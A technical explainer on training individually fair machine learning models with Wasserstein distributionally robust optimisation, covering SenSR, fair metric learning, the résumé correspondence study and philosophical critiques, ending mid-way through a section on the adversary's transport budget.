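# Training for individual fairness with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation

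## Background: similar treatment, transport distance and robust training

Training for individual fairness with Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation is a group of methods for making machine learning models treat people alike when they differ only in ways that should not matter for the decision, such as the gender or race that a name on a job application suggests. The methods search for the changes of this kind that most damage the model's performance, then train the model on the changed data. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) introduced the first of them, Sensitive Subspace Robustness (SenSR), in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. They drew on a definition of fairness from theoretical computer science, a type of field experiment from labour economics, optimal transport (the mathematics of moving mass efficiently), and a style of training developed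 to protect models against malicious inputs.

### Individual and group fairness

The definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a distance $d_x$ between people, which is small when two people are similar for the task in question. Two loan applicants who are equally able to repay would be close together, whatever else sets them apart. A model $h$, which turns the description $x$ of a person into an output $h(x)$, is individually fair if

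$$d_y(h(x_1), h(x_2)) \le L \, d_x(x_1, x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2,$$

where $d_y$ is a distance between outputs and the constant $L$ limits how fast the output may change as one moves from person to person. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues wrote it without the $L$, which amounts to choosing the scale of the distances so that $L = 1$. Their outputs are probabilities, and for a yes-or-no decision one of their choices of $d_y$ is simply the difference between two people's chances of a yes. So if two applicants stand 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 50% and 70%.

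A model that gives everybody the same odds satisfies the condition but is useless, so Dwork and colleagues asked for the model with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy it. For a finite list of people, this is a linear program that standard software can solve, but it needs a constraint for every pair, and a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs. The solution also covers only the people on the list. Training a model on past applicants and using it on future ones requires extending the solution to people outside the list, which is a separate problem.

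Group fairness, the main alternative, compares averages. Its best-known form, statistical parity, requires that each outcome be equally common in the protected group and in everyone else. *SenSR* (2019), an article for general readers from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gives the example of a lender who wants men and women to receive the same average credit limit and achieves this by giving very high limits to women in California and low ones to all other women. To use invented numbers, if men average 10,000 dollars, the lender can match that average exactly by giving a fifth of the women 42,000 dollars and the rest 2,000. Women outside California would still have good reason to complain. Dwork and colleagues described a worse variant in hiring, in which a firm interviews the expected number of minority candidates but takes no care to invite the strong ones.

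Despite such cases, most research went into group fairness, which needs only a column in the data that records group membership. Individual fairness needs $d_x$, and for many tasks nobody agreed on what $d_x$ should be. Dwork and colleagues themselves counted access to the distance among the most challenging parts of their framework, and imagined that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. According to Yurochkin and colleagues, the difficulty of obtaining $d_x$ was why others had dismissed individual fairness as impractical. They call $d_x$ the fair metric, and they call people who are close together under it *comparable* instead of similar, because two comparable people may differ greatly in race, gender or any other trait that the metric does not count. By 2019 several groups had begun to learn fair metrics from data, which made the old definition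 worth revisiting.

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, describe a second, less well-known obstacle. The condition covers every conceivable pair, including pairs so rare that no sample would ever reveal a violation, and Lipschitz limits are hard to enforce on a model during training. A usable version would have to average over a population while still comparing each person with their own counterparts.

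### The résumé experiment

Economists had been making comparisons of this kind for decades through correspondence studies, in which the investigator sends out applications that match in everything relevant but differ in a sensitive detail, then counts the replies. The most famous is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried a white-sounding name (Emily Walsh, Greg Baker) and which an African-American-sounding one (Lakisha Washington, Jamal Jones). They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those that people in a Chicago street survey did not readily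 connect with the expected race.

Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. This 50% advantage is about what eight more years of work experience would have brought. A stronger résumé also helped white-sounding applicants more, raising their callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%, compared with 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the gap in callbacks can only come from the names. However, the study measured callbacks, not jobs or wages, and they acknowledge that a name is only an indirect sign of race, which some employers may have missed.

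Yurochkin and Sun express the experiment mathematically. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if résumé $x$ gets a callback and 0 if not, and let $T$ be the map that exchanges the name on a résumé for one associated with the other race. Discrimination is then the share of résumés for which $h(x) \ne h(T(x))$. The experiment in Boston and Chicago did not measure this share directly, because no employer received the same résumé under both names. Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare only average callback rates, in which decisions that a new name would flip in one direction cancel those it would flip in the other. Their counts by advertisement suggest some cancelling, since 8.4% of employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names and 3.5% favoured those with African-American-sounding names, though differences between the résumés themselves may account for part of both figures.

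The difficulty disappears when a trained model takes the employer's place, because the investigator can feed it both versions of the same résumé and compare the outputs. She also no longer has to choose $T$ by hand. Exchanging names is one of many changes that leave an applicant comparable, and it may not be the one that produces the worst output. The methods in this family automate the correspondence study, including the choice of what to change, by optimising over all changes that are small under the fair metric.

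### Moving one population onto another

Limiting how far such a search may go requires a distance between whole populations, which optimal transport provides. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the usual picture of two piles of sand. A *coupling* specifies how much sand to move from each origin to each destination to reshape one pile into the other. Given a cost $c(x, x')$ for moving one unit from $x$ to $x'$, the Wasserstein distance between the piles is the lowest total cost of any coupling.

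A coupling between two small populations can be written as a matrix whose rows add up to the weights in the first population and whose columns add up to the weights in the second. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) shows that with two people in each population, only one number, $s$, is free. Suppose the first population has two applicants with half the weight each, Emily with six years of experience and Lakisha with four. In the second population the names are swapped, so Lakisha has six years and Emily has four. Let the transport cost be 1 for each year of experience added or removed. The table gives the cost of every move twice, once with 3 added for a change of name and once with nothing added.

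| Move | Weight moved | Cost if a new name costs 3 | Cost if a new name is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily, 6 years → Lakisha, 6 years | $s$ | 3 | 0 |
| Emily, 6 years → Emily, 4 years | $\tfrac12 - s$ | 2 | 2 |
| Lakisha, 4 years → Lakisha, 6 years | $\tfrac12 - s$ | 2 | 2 |
| Lakisha, 4 years → Emily, 4 years | $s$ | 3 | 0 |
| Total cost | | $2 + 2s$ | $2 - 4s$ |

No weight can be negative, so $s$ runs from 0 to ½. When changing a name adds a large distance, the optimal plan is $s = 0$, in which everyone keeps her name but her experience changes, and the distance between the populations is 2. When changing a name adds no distance, the optimal plan is $s = \tfrac12$, in which everyone keeps her experience, and the distance between the populations is 0. The second column, where changing a name adds no distance, is a crude fair metric. Yurochkin and colleagues call the Wasserstein distance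 based on such a metric the fair Wasserstein distance. Under it, a population and its name-exchanged copy are at distance 0.

Weights need not match person for person. Suppose three applicants with two, four and six years of experience each hold a third of the weight, and the target population has half its weight at three years and half at six. Differences in name again add nothing to the distance. Peyré shows that on a line like this one, filling the destinations from left to right is optimal. The applicant with two years moves to three, which takes a third of the weight a distance of 1. Three years can still take another sixth, so half of the weight of the applicant with four years moves there, a distance of 1, and the other half moves to six, a distance of 2. The applicant with six years stays put. Multiplying each weight by the distance it moves gives a total of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac16 +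 \tfrac26 = \tfrac56$. An applicant can be split this way because the weights stand for shares of a population, and half of the people with four years' experience can go one way and half the other.

Both calculations use plain distance. Many papers use squared distance instead, which penalises long moves disproportionately (the second example would then give 7/6), and loosely call the result a Wasserstein distance.

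Dwork and colleagues' paper already used transport distance, under the name earthmover distance, to work out when individual fairness implies group fairness. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in favourable decision rates that an individually fair model can produce between two groups equals the earthmover distance between them, with plain distance as the transport cost. Groups at zero earthmover distance must therefore get equal rates. Rates can differ when groups are far apart, and for that case Dwork and colleagues proposed a separate procedure, which they called fair affirmative action.

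### Training for the average case and the worst case

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, a number that is large when the output for $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This works well on data that resemble the examples and can fail badly elsewhere. Image classifiers, for instance, give wrong answers after changes to a picture that people can hardly see. Adversarial training answers this by letting an imagined opponent alter each input by a small amount $u$ before the loss counts:

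$$\min_\theta \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|u\| \le r} \ell(\theta; x_i + u, y_i).$$

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives the opponent a whole population to choose. One fixes a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions and minimises the average loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a vendor should stock if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training data, the formula reduces to ordinary training, but if it is too large, the model is trained for unrealistic populations and does poorly on real ones.

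One popular choice is the set of all distributions whose divergence from the data is small, where a divergence measures how much the weights on the examples have changed. The most familiar, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to somebody who is not in the data, so the set contains only reweighted versions of the data. If the data contain Emily at six years and Lakisha at four, the opponent can make Lakisha count for 70% of the population but cannot add an Emily with four years. A few divergences, including total variation, stay finite for people outside the data, but as Kuhn and colleagues note, much of the literature excludes these people by an extra rule. Dropping the rule would not help much here, because total variation does not depend on whether a new person is Lakisha under another name or a complete stranger.

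A Wasserstein set contains every population reachable from the data within a transport budget $\varepsilon$. Transport changes people's attributes, so these populations can include people who are not in the data. Under the metric that ignores names, Emily with four years of experience is at distance zero from someone in the data, so the set includes populations containing her for every budget. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, again with plain distance as the transport cost, the opponent can rename everybody and still shift a twentieth of the population by two years of experience. Adversarial training limits each change separately, while this budget limits only the average change, so the opponent can use all of it where the model is weakest.

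Training for individual fairness calls for a transport distance rather than a divergence, which can only reweight existing examples. Real data rarely include two applicants who differ only in name, so a correspondence study makes up the missing one. Reweighting is useful for a different problem. Yurochkin and colleagues cite work by Hashimoto and others, who used a divergence set to keep training from neglecting a minority with few examples.

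### How the two lines met

The training method came from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, who wanted neural networks to withstand imperceptible changes to inputs. They used a Wasserstein set, typically measuring movement by squared distance. Finding the worst population under an arbitrary limit on movement is intractable for such models, so they replaced the limit with a penalty per unit of movement. When the penalty is high enough and the loss smooth enough, the search for the worst change has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

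Yurochkin and colleagues were looking for theoretical guarantees for individual fairness. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, they happened to be attending a reading group on adversarial robustness at the same time and noticed that the two problems had the same form. Sinha and colleagues had used a transport cost that was low for changes too small to notice. Changing the name on a résumé is easy to notice but should make no difference, so a fair metric assigns it a small distance. Using the square of this metric as the transport cost turned the defence against tampering into a way to train fair models.

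Combining these ideas changed Dwork's definition in two ways, as Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge. Their condition limits an average over a population rather than applying to every pair of people, as Dwork's does, so it detects violations only in aggregate. It also compares the output for each altered person with the correct label, instead of comparing two people's outputs with each other, so a model can fail the test by being inaccurate as well as by being unfair.

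## The fair metric: deciding which changes are sensitive

"Ignore the name" has to become a formula before a computer can use it, and the formula must give a distance between any two rows of data. Yurochkin and colleagues use the squared distance

$$d_x(x, x')^2 = (x - x')^\top \Sigma \, (x - x').$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are lists of numbers describing two people, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. Statisticians call this kind of distance a Mahalanobis distance. $\Sigma$ must be positive semidefinite, which means the formula never gives a negative result. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to ordinary squared distance. SenSR uses the squared fair distance as its transport cost, and $\Sigma$ is the only part of the method that separates differences that should matter from those that should not.

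### Which differences cost nothing

The distance ignores a direction if $\Sigma = I - aa^\top$, where $a$ is a unit vector along that direction. Multiplying a difference $x - x'$ by this matrix removes the part along $a$ and keeps the rest, so two people who differ only along $a$ are at distance 0. For several directions, $\Sigma = I - QQ^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as those directions. This space is the sensitive subspace, and $\Sigma$ projects onto its orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors perpendicular to it.

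Two features are enough to show how much depends on the choice of direction. Suppose an employer's data give each applicant an experience score and a name score on the same scale, and a higher name score means that the name is more common among men. To ignore names, take $a = (0, 1)$. Alternatively, the employer could fit a model that predicts gender from both scores and ignore whatever predicts it. If the men in the data have longer careers, the model might have a coefficient of 3 for experience and 4 for the name. Dividing by the length of this vector, which is 5, gives $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two matrices are

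$$\Sigma_{\text{name}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{predictor}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Difference between two applicants | Squared distance, names ignored | Squared distance, gender predictor ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Name +1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Experience +1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Experience +3, name +4 | 9 | 0 |
| Experience +4, name −3 | 16 | 25 |

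The second matrix still assigns a positive distance to a change of name alone, and it reduces the distance for differences in experience because experience is correlated with gender in these data. Whether an employer should overlook part of a gap in experience for that reason is a moral question that we cannot settle with a regression.

Ignoring both directions would be worse, because two independent directions span the whole plane. $\Sigma$ then becomes 0, all applicants become comparable, and only a model that treats everybody identically is fair. With hundreds of features, ignoring a few directions leaves many others, but each added direction still removes information the model could legitimately have used.

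A metric built from a projector also assigns the same distance to one unit of movement in every direction outside the sensitive subspace, so the choice of units matters. One of the SenSR experiments uses Adult, a dataset of about 45,000 people, to predict who earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Yurochkin and colleagues divided each continuous feature by its standard deviation, so one standard deviation of age counts as much as one standard deviation of weekly working hours, leaving aside any overlap with the sensitive directions. They gave each occupation its own column of zeros and ones, so a change of occupation alters two columns by 1 each and contributes at most 2 to the squared distance. These relative weights result from ordinary data preparation and were not chosen for fairness.

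### Directions from experts and from regression

The simplest way to choose sensitive directions is to have an expert list them. In the Adult dataset, the expert can name the gender and race columns. For text, Yurochkin and colleagues used a word embedding that represents each word as a point with 300 coordinates, and they took the embeddings of 94 first names as sensitive directions. The difference between any two listed names then lies in the sensitive subspace, so all 94 names are at distance 0 from one another. They warn that a model trained with too specific a list may not be fair beyond it.

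Removing a column is rarely enough, because other features give the attribute away. Adult records whether a person is a husband or a wife, for instance. When the sensitive attribute $K$ is known for at least some people, one can fit a softmax model, the extension of logistic regression to more than two categories:

$$\mathbb{P}(K = l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(a_l^\top x + b_l)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} \exp(a_m^\top x + b_m)}, \qquad l = 1, \dots, k.$$

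The features enter this formula only through the products $a_l^\top x$, so a move perpendicular to every $a_l$ leaves the predicted attribute unchanged. Any change in the prediction comes from movement within the span of the $a_l$, so this span becomes the sensitive subspace. With two categories, logistic regression gives a single vector. For a continuous attribute such as age, another generalised linear model can replace the softmax.

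For Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues set the gender column to zero and fitted a regularised logistic regression to predict gender from the other features. The regression's coefficient vector $w_g$, the gender column $e_g$ and the race column $e_r$ span a three-dimensional sensitive subspace. An imagined adversary can change a person's recorded gender, or shift all the features that predict gender in the proportions given by $w_g$, without adding to the distance. Race contributes only its own column, so changes to features that hint at race still count almost fully towards the distance. The proportions in $w_g$ reflect only correlation, whereas distances built from causal models use an account of what the attribute influences.

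This approach needs the sensitive attribute only to learn the metric, not to train the classifier or use it on new people. A bank that is not allowed to record its customers' race could fit the softmax model on a small sample of volunteers, keep $\Sigma$ and delete the sample.

### Directions from groups of comparable examples

Sometimes nobody has recorded the attribute, but somebody can say which examples are comparable. Yurochkin and colleagues handle this case with a factor model, which explains many observed numbers by a few hidden ones:

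$$\varphi_i = A u_i + B v_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $u_i$ contains its sensitive attributes, $v_i$ contains its relevant attributes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Only $\varphi_i$ is observed. The aim is to find the span of the columns of $A$, the directions in which sensitive attributes move the embedding.

Within a group of comparable examples, $v_i$ is roughly constant, so subtracting the group's average cancels $B v_i$ and leaves the sensitive variation plus noise. The following example uses invented coordinates for four words: king (1, 8), queen (5, 8), man (2, 3) and woman (4, 3). Most of the variation across all four words is in the second coordinate, which separates royalty from commoners. If king and queen form one group and man and woman another, subtracting each group's average leaves (−2, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). This removes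 the royalty difference and leaves variation only in the first coordinate, which represents gender.

SenSR's Algorithm 3 does the same for any number of groups. Let $\Phi_g$ hold the embeddings of group $g$, one per row, and let $H_g$ be the matrix that subtracts the group's average. The algorithm solves

$$\min_{A, W_1, \dots, W_G} \; \frac12 \sum_{g=1}^{G} \left\| H_g \Phi_g - W_g A^\top \right\|_F^2,$$

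where $\| \cdot \|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all entries and $W_g$ says how far each member of the group lies along each direction. It then turns the columns of $A$ into perpendicular vectors of length 1, collects them in $Q$, and returns $\Sigma = I - QQ^\top$. One can solve the minimisation by stacking the centred groups and taking a singular value decomposition (SVD), which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The user decides how many to keep.

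For names, Yurochkin and colleagues treated about 11,000 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group and kept the top 50 directions. They used no information about the race or gender associated with any name. Only 32 of the 94 names in their evaluation were among these baby names.

The grouping is the method's weak point. If members of a group differ in something relevant, the algorithm treats that difference as sensitive too, and the metric ignores it. Noise that is much stronger in some directions than in others can cause similar errors.

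Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, developed this factor analysis as the first of their two methods. Their second needs only pairs of examples, each with a yes-or-no answer to the question of whether the two are comparable. It assumes that the answer is yes with probability

$$\frac{2}{1 + \exp\left(d_x(x, x')^2\right)}.$$

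At distance 0 the answer is always yes, at a squared distance of 1 it is yes 54% of the time, and at a squared distance of 3 it is yes less than 10% of the time. The method looks for the positive semidefinite $\Sigma$ that makes the collected answers most likely. This matrix can give some differences a small weight and others a large one, so it need not be a projector. The relative weights come from human answers instead of from the units of measurement.

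### Asking people who is similar

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumed less about the form of the distance but more about the person judging it. This person, the human fairness arbiter, is fair-minded, knows the task, and can judge similarity without being able to write down a formula for it. The arbiter can say fairly easily whether $a$ is closer to $b$ or to $c$, but questions about the numerical distance between $a$ and $b$ are hard to answer consistently, so the method should use them rarely.

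Ilvento observed that individual fairness does not need exact distances. If an estimate is too small, a model that respects it also respects the true distance. Underestimates are easy to get by choosing one person as a representative. If Ana is 0.3 from the representative and Ben is 0.5, the triangle inequality places them between 0.2 and 0.8 apart, so 0.2 is a safe value. To find everyone's distance from the representative, the algorithm

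1. sorts all the people from nearest to farthest, using only the easy questions;
2. asks for the numerical distance of the first and last person in the list;
3. gives everyone in between the same distance if the two numbers differ by at most a tolerance $\alpha$, and otherwise cuts the list in half and repeats step 2 on each half.

Sorting a thousand people takes around 10,000 easy questions. The number of hard questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, or with $1/\alpha$ if that is larger. A single representative misses many differences, since two people equally far from her appear identical. Using several representatives and taking the largest of their underestimates gets closer to the true distance, and the result is still an underestimate. Ilvento trains classifiers to predict whether somebody is more than a given distance from each representative, which extends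 the result to new people.

Safe estimates reduce a model's accuracy, because it has to treat people alike who are further apart than the estimate suggests. The resulting distance also rises in steps, so a gradient search like SenSR's could not use it without smoothing. Ilvento's paper is theoretical and reports no trial with real arbiters.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked real people to rate defendants. COMPAS is a tool that helps American judges with bail decisions by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each rated the same 200 defendants from Florida on a five-point scale for the chance of another crime within two years, which took 71 minutes on average. The researchers then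 fitted Mahalanobis distances with three existing algorithms, treating defendants with similar ratings as similar.

The learned distances were clearly better than ordinary distance at predicting which of two unseen defendants had a rating closer to a third's, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the nearest neighbours. In a separate test on COMPAS's own scores, the best learned distance got the order wrong in 29% to 38% of comparisons, against 31% to 40% for ordinary distance. Wang and colleagues call that a large margin, but the gaps of two to five percentage points are about as large as their reported uncertainties.

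A bigger problem is that the participants who gave the ratings had an incentive to predict reoffending accurately but no particular incentive to be fair. They saw each defendant's demographic details, and a bonus rewarded bail decisions that matched whether the person had reoffended. If they rated black defendants as riskier than white defendants with the same record, the learned distance would place the two groups apart, and a model could treat them differently and still count as fair.

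The most recent work returns to the easy question. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need no numerical distances and allow experts to make mistakes. In their model, the expert says that $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp\left(d_x(x_i, x_k)^2\right)}{\exp\left(d_x(x_i, x_j)^2\right) + \exp\left(d_x(x_i, x_k)^2\right)}.$$

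If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the expert picks the nearer person 73% of the time. If they are 1 and 5, the expert does so 98% of the time. Gradient descent can fail to find the best matrix if it starts from a bad point, so the algorithm first builds a random walk over pairs of people that lands more often on pairs the experts judged to be far apart. How often the walk lands on each pair gives a rough distance for that pair. An eigenvector calculation turns these distances into a starting matrix, which gradient descent then refines. Olson and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly like $e^{-T} + 1/n$ after $T$ steps with $n$ people.

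They assume that the matrix has low rank, so the metric counts differences along only a few directions and ignores the rest. In their synthetic experiments, only three of 20 directions count towards the distance. SenSR does the opposite, ignoring differences along a few directions and counting all others.

To test the learned metric in practice, Olson and colleagues used it to train networks with SenSeI, then measured the networks' fairness under both the learned metric and the true one. On two synthetic and three real datasets, the two measurements differed by less than 1%. In every case, however, the "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer generated the experts' answers from the same model that the method assumes. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a metric, but it does not test whether people have one. With 120 people there are about 1.7 million possible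 questions, and the simulated experts answered half of them. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need more than 2,300 hours to do the same.

Other recent papers mostly work around the lack of a fair metric. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people in which similarity is known for only some pairs. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies individual fairness to prompting language models and assumes that the algorithm receives a metric.

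### The judgement inside the matrix

Someone has to choose the list of names, group the examples or answer the questions, and the metric can be no fairer than those choices. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objected that defining a similarity metric that everybody accepts would seem to require solving a hard fairness problem first. The philosopher Will Fleisher develops this objection in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021). He imagines two college applicants with similar grades and test scores from the same school, one from a less wealthy family. If the metric ignores wealth, they are 0.01 apart, and a model that scores one 0.9 and the other 0.7 is unfair. But the metric ignores wealth only because somebody has already judged that wealth should not count. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness without circularity. *The Flawed Foundations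 of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) similarly calls the principle of consistency empty until a substantive idea of fairness settles which cases are alike.

This seems right about definitions, but a training method can take the moral judgement as an input without justifying it. How difficult that judgement is depends on the task. Few people would dispute that a first name should not affect the sentiment score of a restaurant review, and a projector that ignores names is enough for that task. Bail is much harder, because a long arrest record may reflect a person's conduct or how heavily the police patrol the neighbourhood, and a list of sensitive directions cannot settle which.

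People also disagree about similarity itself. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls it an "essentially contested construct", and criticises Dwork and colleagues for playing this down when they suggested that the metric could reflect the best approximation society agrees on. In Wang and colleagues' survey, for example, some participants would have granted bail to none of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, while one would have granted it to 76.5% of them.

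Fleisher doubts that a single number can capture similarity when several values are at stake. Suppose an admissions officer cannot choose between a gifted musician and a promising chemist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better grade for the musician would settle the choice. Usually it does not, which suggests that no common scale measures both. SenSR avoids part of this difficulty, because declaring names irrelevant does not require weighing music against chemistry, but it still measures every change outside the sensitive subspace on a single scale.

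Fleisher also objects that SenSR gives up one of the main benefits of the original idea. Dwork and colleagues wanted a metric that could take group membership into account, for instance to correct for past disadvantage. A method that demands the same result whenever the sensitive attribute changes cannot count affirmative action as fair. He is right about the subspaces that Yurochkin and colleagues chose, which include the attribute's own column, but the Mahalanobis form is more flexible. In the two-feature example, the matrix based on the gender predictor puts a woman at distance 0 from a man with more experience, while leaving some distance between a man and a woman with equal experience. A model could favour the woman over the equally experienced man and still satisfy the condition, so whoever picks $\Sigma$ decides whether to allow this.

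Fleisher also points out that treating similar people similarly does not guarantee fair treatment, since a college could meet that standard by rejecting everybody. SenSR's loss penalises such a model for its errors, but this does not help when the labels are unjust, for example because past admissions officers turned away good candidates.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, questions whether the approach is individual at all. A model gives the same output to any two people with the same features, so it still judges them by generalisation, and in that sense individual fairness is a special case of group fairness. In Ilvento's example of what features can leave out, a year away from school means one thing if the student was ill and another if the school suspended her. Ilvento would let the arbiter ask for more information, but a matrix applied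 to a fixed set of columns can't take into account anything outside them.

Fleisher notes that human arbiters' biases can be systematic, in which case collecting more answers will not average them out. Ilvento had suggested a check in which an arbiter first says whether a sensitive feature should affect a comparison. If the answer is no, other arbiters judge the same comparison with the feature removed or changed, and a different judgment is a warning of bias. Ilvento admits that this is not a complete solution, and leaves the selection of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society. She also proposes learning a separate metric from each arbiter before merging the metrics, so that an arbiter can be replaced later without starting again.

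The strongest argument for writing down a metric, even a disputed one, is that critics can then examine it. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that individual fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any failure should produce finite evidence. With a metric, two people and their outputs can be enough evidence. Someone who thinks the metric is wrong can point to the same pair and say why they are not comparable. Ilvento expects disputes over such cases to be easier to resolve than disputes over group statistics, and says she would worry about any system whose arbiters never disagreed. Yurochkin and colleagues prove a bound on the harm that small errors in $\Sigma$ can do. Ilvento thinks that if arbiters agree with one another but no algorithm can reproduce their judgements for new people, the task may be too complex to automate.

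## The Wasserstein ball and the worst case inside it

A fair metric compares two people, but distributionally robust training needs a set of populations. SenSR builds this set from the metric by assigning a penalty to every change to a person and including every population that an adversary can reach with an average penalty no greater than a fixed limit.

### The price of a change

Each training example is a pair $(x, y)$ of features and correct label, for instance a loan applicant and whether she repaid. Yurochkin and colleagues set the cost of turning one example into another at

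$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases} d_x(x,x')^2 & \text{if } y = y', \\ \infty & \text{if } y \ne y'. \end{cases}$$

They charge squared fair distance, and so do all the calculations below unless the text says otherwise.

Changing a label has infinite transport cost, so every population the adversary can reach has the same share of each label as the data. If relabelling were allowed, the adversary could make even a perfect model look bad by turning good borrowers into bad ones without changing their features.

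The rule assumes that the correct label for Emily stays correct when her name is changed to Lakisha. This is easy to accept for a name, but harder for the Adult dataset, where the sensitive subspace includes a direction that shifts every feature that helps predict gender. Moving far enough along that direction changes a person's working hours and occupation, which affect income, but the income label stays fixed.

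The fair Wasserstein distance $W(P, Q)$ is the lowest average cost of any coupling between $P$ and $Q$. If $P_n$ is the population that gives each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$, the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the data is

$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon = \{P : W(P, P_n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The cost is a squared distance and the definition takes no square root, so $\varepsilon$ is in squared units. A ball with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ here would have radius 0.1 in papers that take the root.

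*Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) had already shaped such a ball with a matrix. It used Mahalanobis transport costs learned from pairs of examples, with a matrix that places two examples close together if they belong together and keeps them apart otherwise. SenSR uses the same kind of cost, but its matrix encodes a judgement about which differences should count.

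### Two versions of distributionally robust fairness

The worst-case loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is the highest average loss on any population in the ball:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Yurochkin and colleagues call a model $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distributionally robustly fair (DRF) if $L_\varepsilon(\theta) \le \delta$. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, attribute their definition to the same paper but subtract the ordinary loss first:

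$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \le \delta.$$

The left-hand side is the robustness gap. A model can satisfy the 2021 condition and fail the original one. Suppose a model gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying, and the loss is the usual logarithmic one. Its loss is 0.69 for everybody, and no change of features can raise it, so the gap is 0. The model satisfies the 2021 condition for any $\delta$ and fails the original one for any $\delta$ below 0.69. Any model that satisfies the original condition also satisfies the 2021 one at the same $\delta$, because losses are never negative and so the gap cannot exceed the worst-case loss.

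This makes the original condition look stricter, but in practice $\delta$ has to suit the task. If repayment is hard to predict and good models have a loss of 0.5, a useful $\delta$ must be above 0.5. A model whose loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the adversary changes names would then pass, although its gap of 0.2 is a clear warning. The gap is therefore the better measure of fairness, and the work on SenSR seems to reflect this view. The theoretical part of the 2019 SenSR paper defines an individually fair model as one with a small gap, and *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) states the auditor's problem in the same form. In training, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the gap, so minimising it trades accuracy on the data against robustness one for one.

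However, the gap does not directly capture discrimination against someone the model already wrongly refuses. Suppose a model refuses Lakisha, who would have repaid, but would have accepted her under the name Emily. Her loss is already high and a new name would lower it, so the adversary keeps her name and she adds nothing to the gap. The discrimination affects the gap only through other people, such as good borrowers called Emily, whom the model refuses once the adversary renames them. The original definition includes Lakisha's loss, but only as an ordinary error. A measure based on changes in output, like the one in SenSeI, would detect her case directly.

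### What an average budget allows

The budget limits the average squared distance and leaves the adversary free to decide who moves. With 100 people and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the squared distances may add up to 1. The adversary can spend this in many ways:

| Who moves | Fair distance moved |
|---|---|
| All 100 people | 0.1 each |
| 25 people | 0.2 each |
| 4 people | 0.5 each |
| 1 person | 1 |
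| A quarter of one person's weight | 2 |

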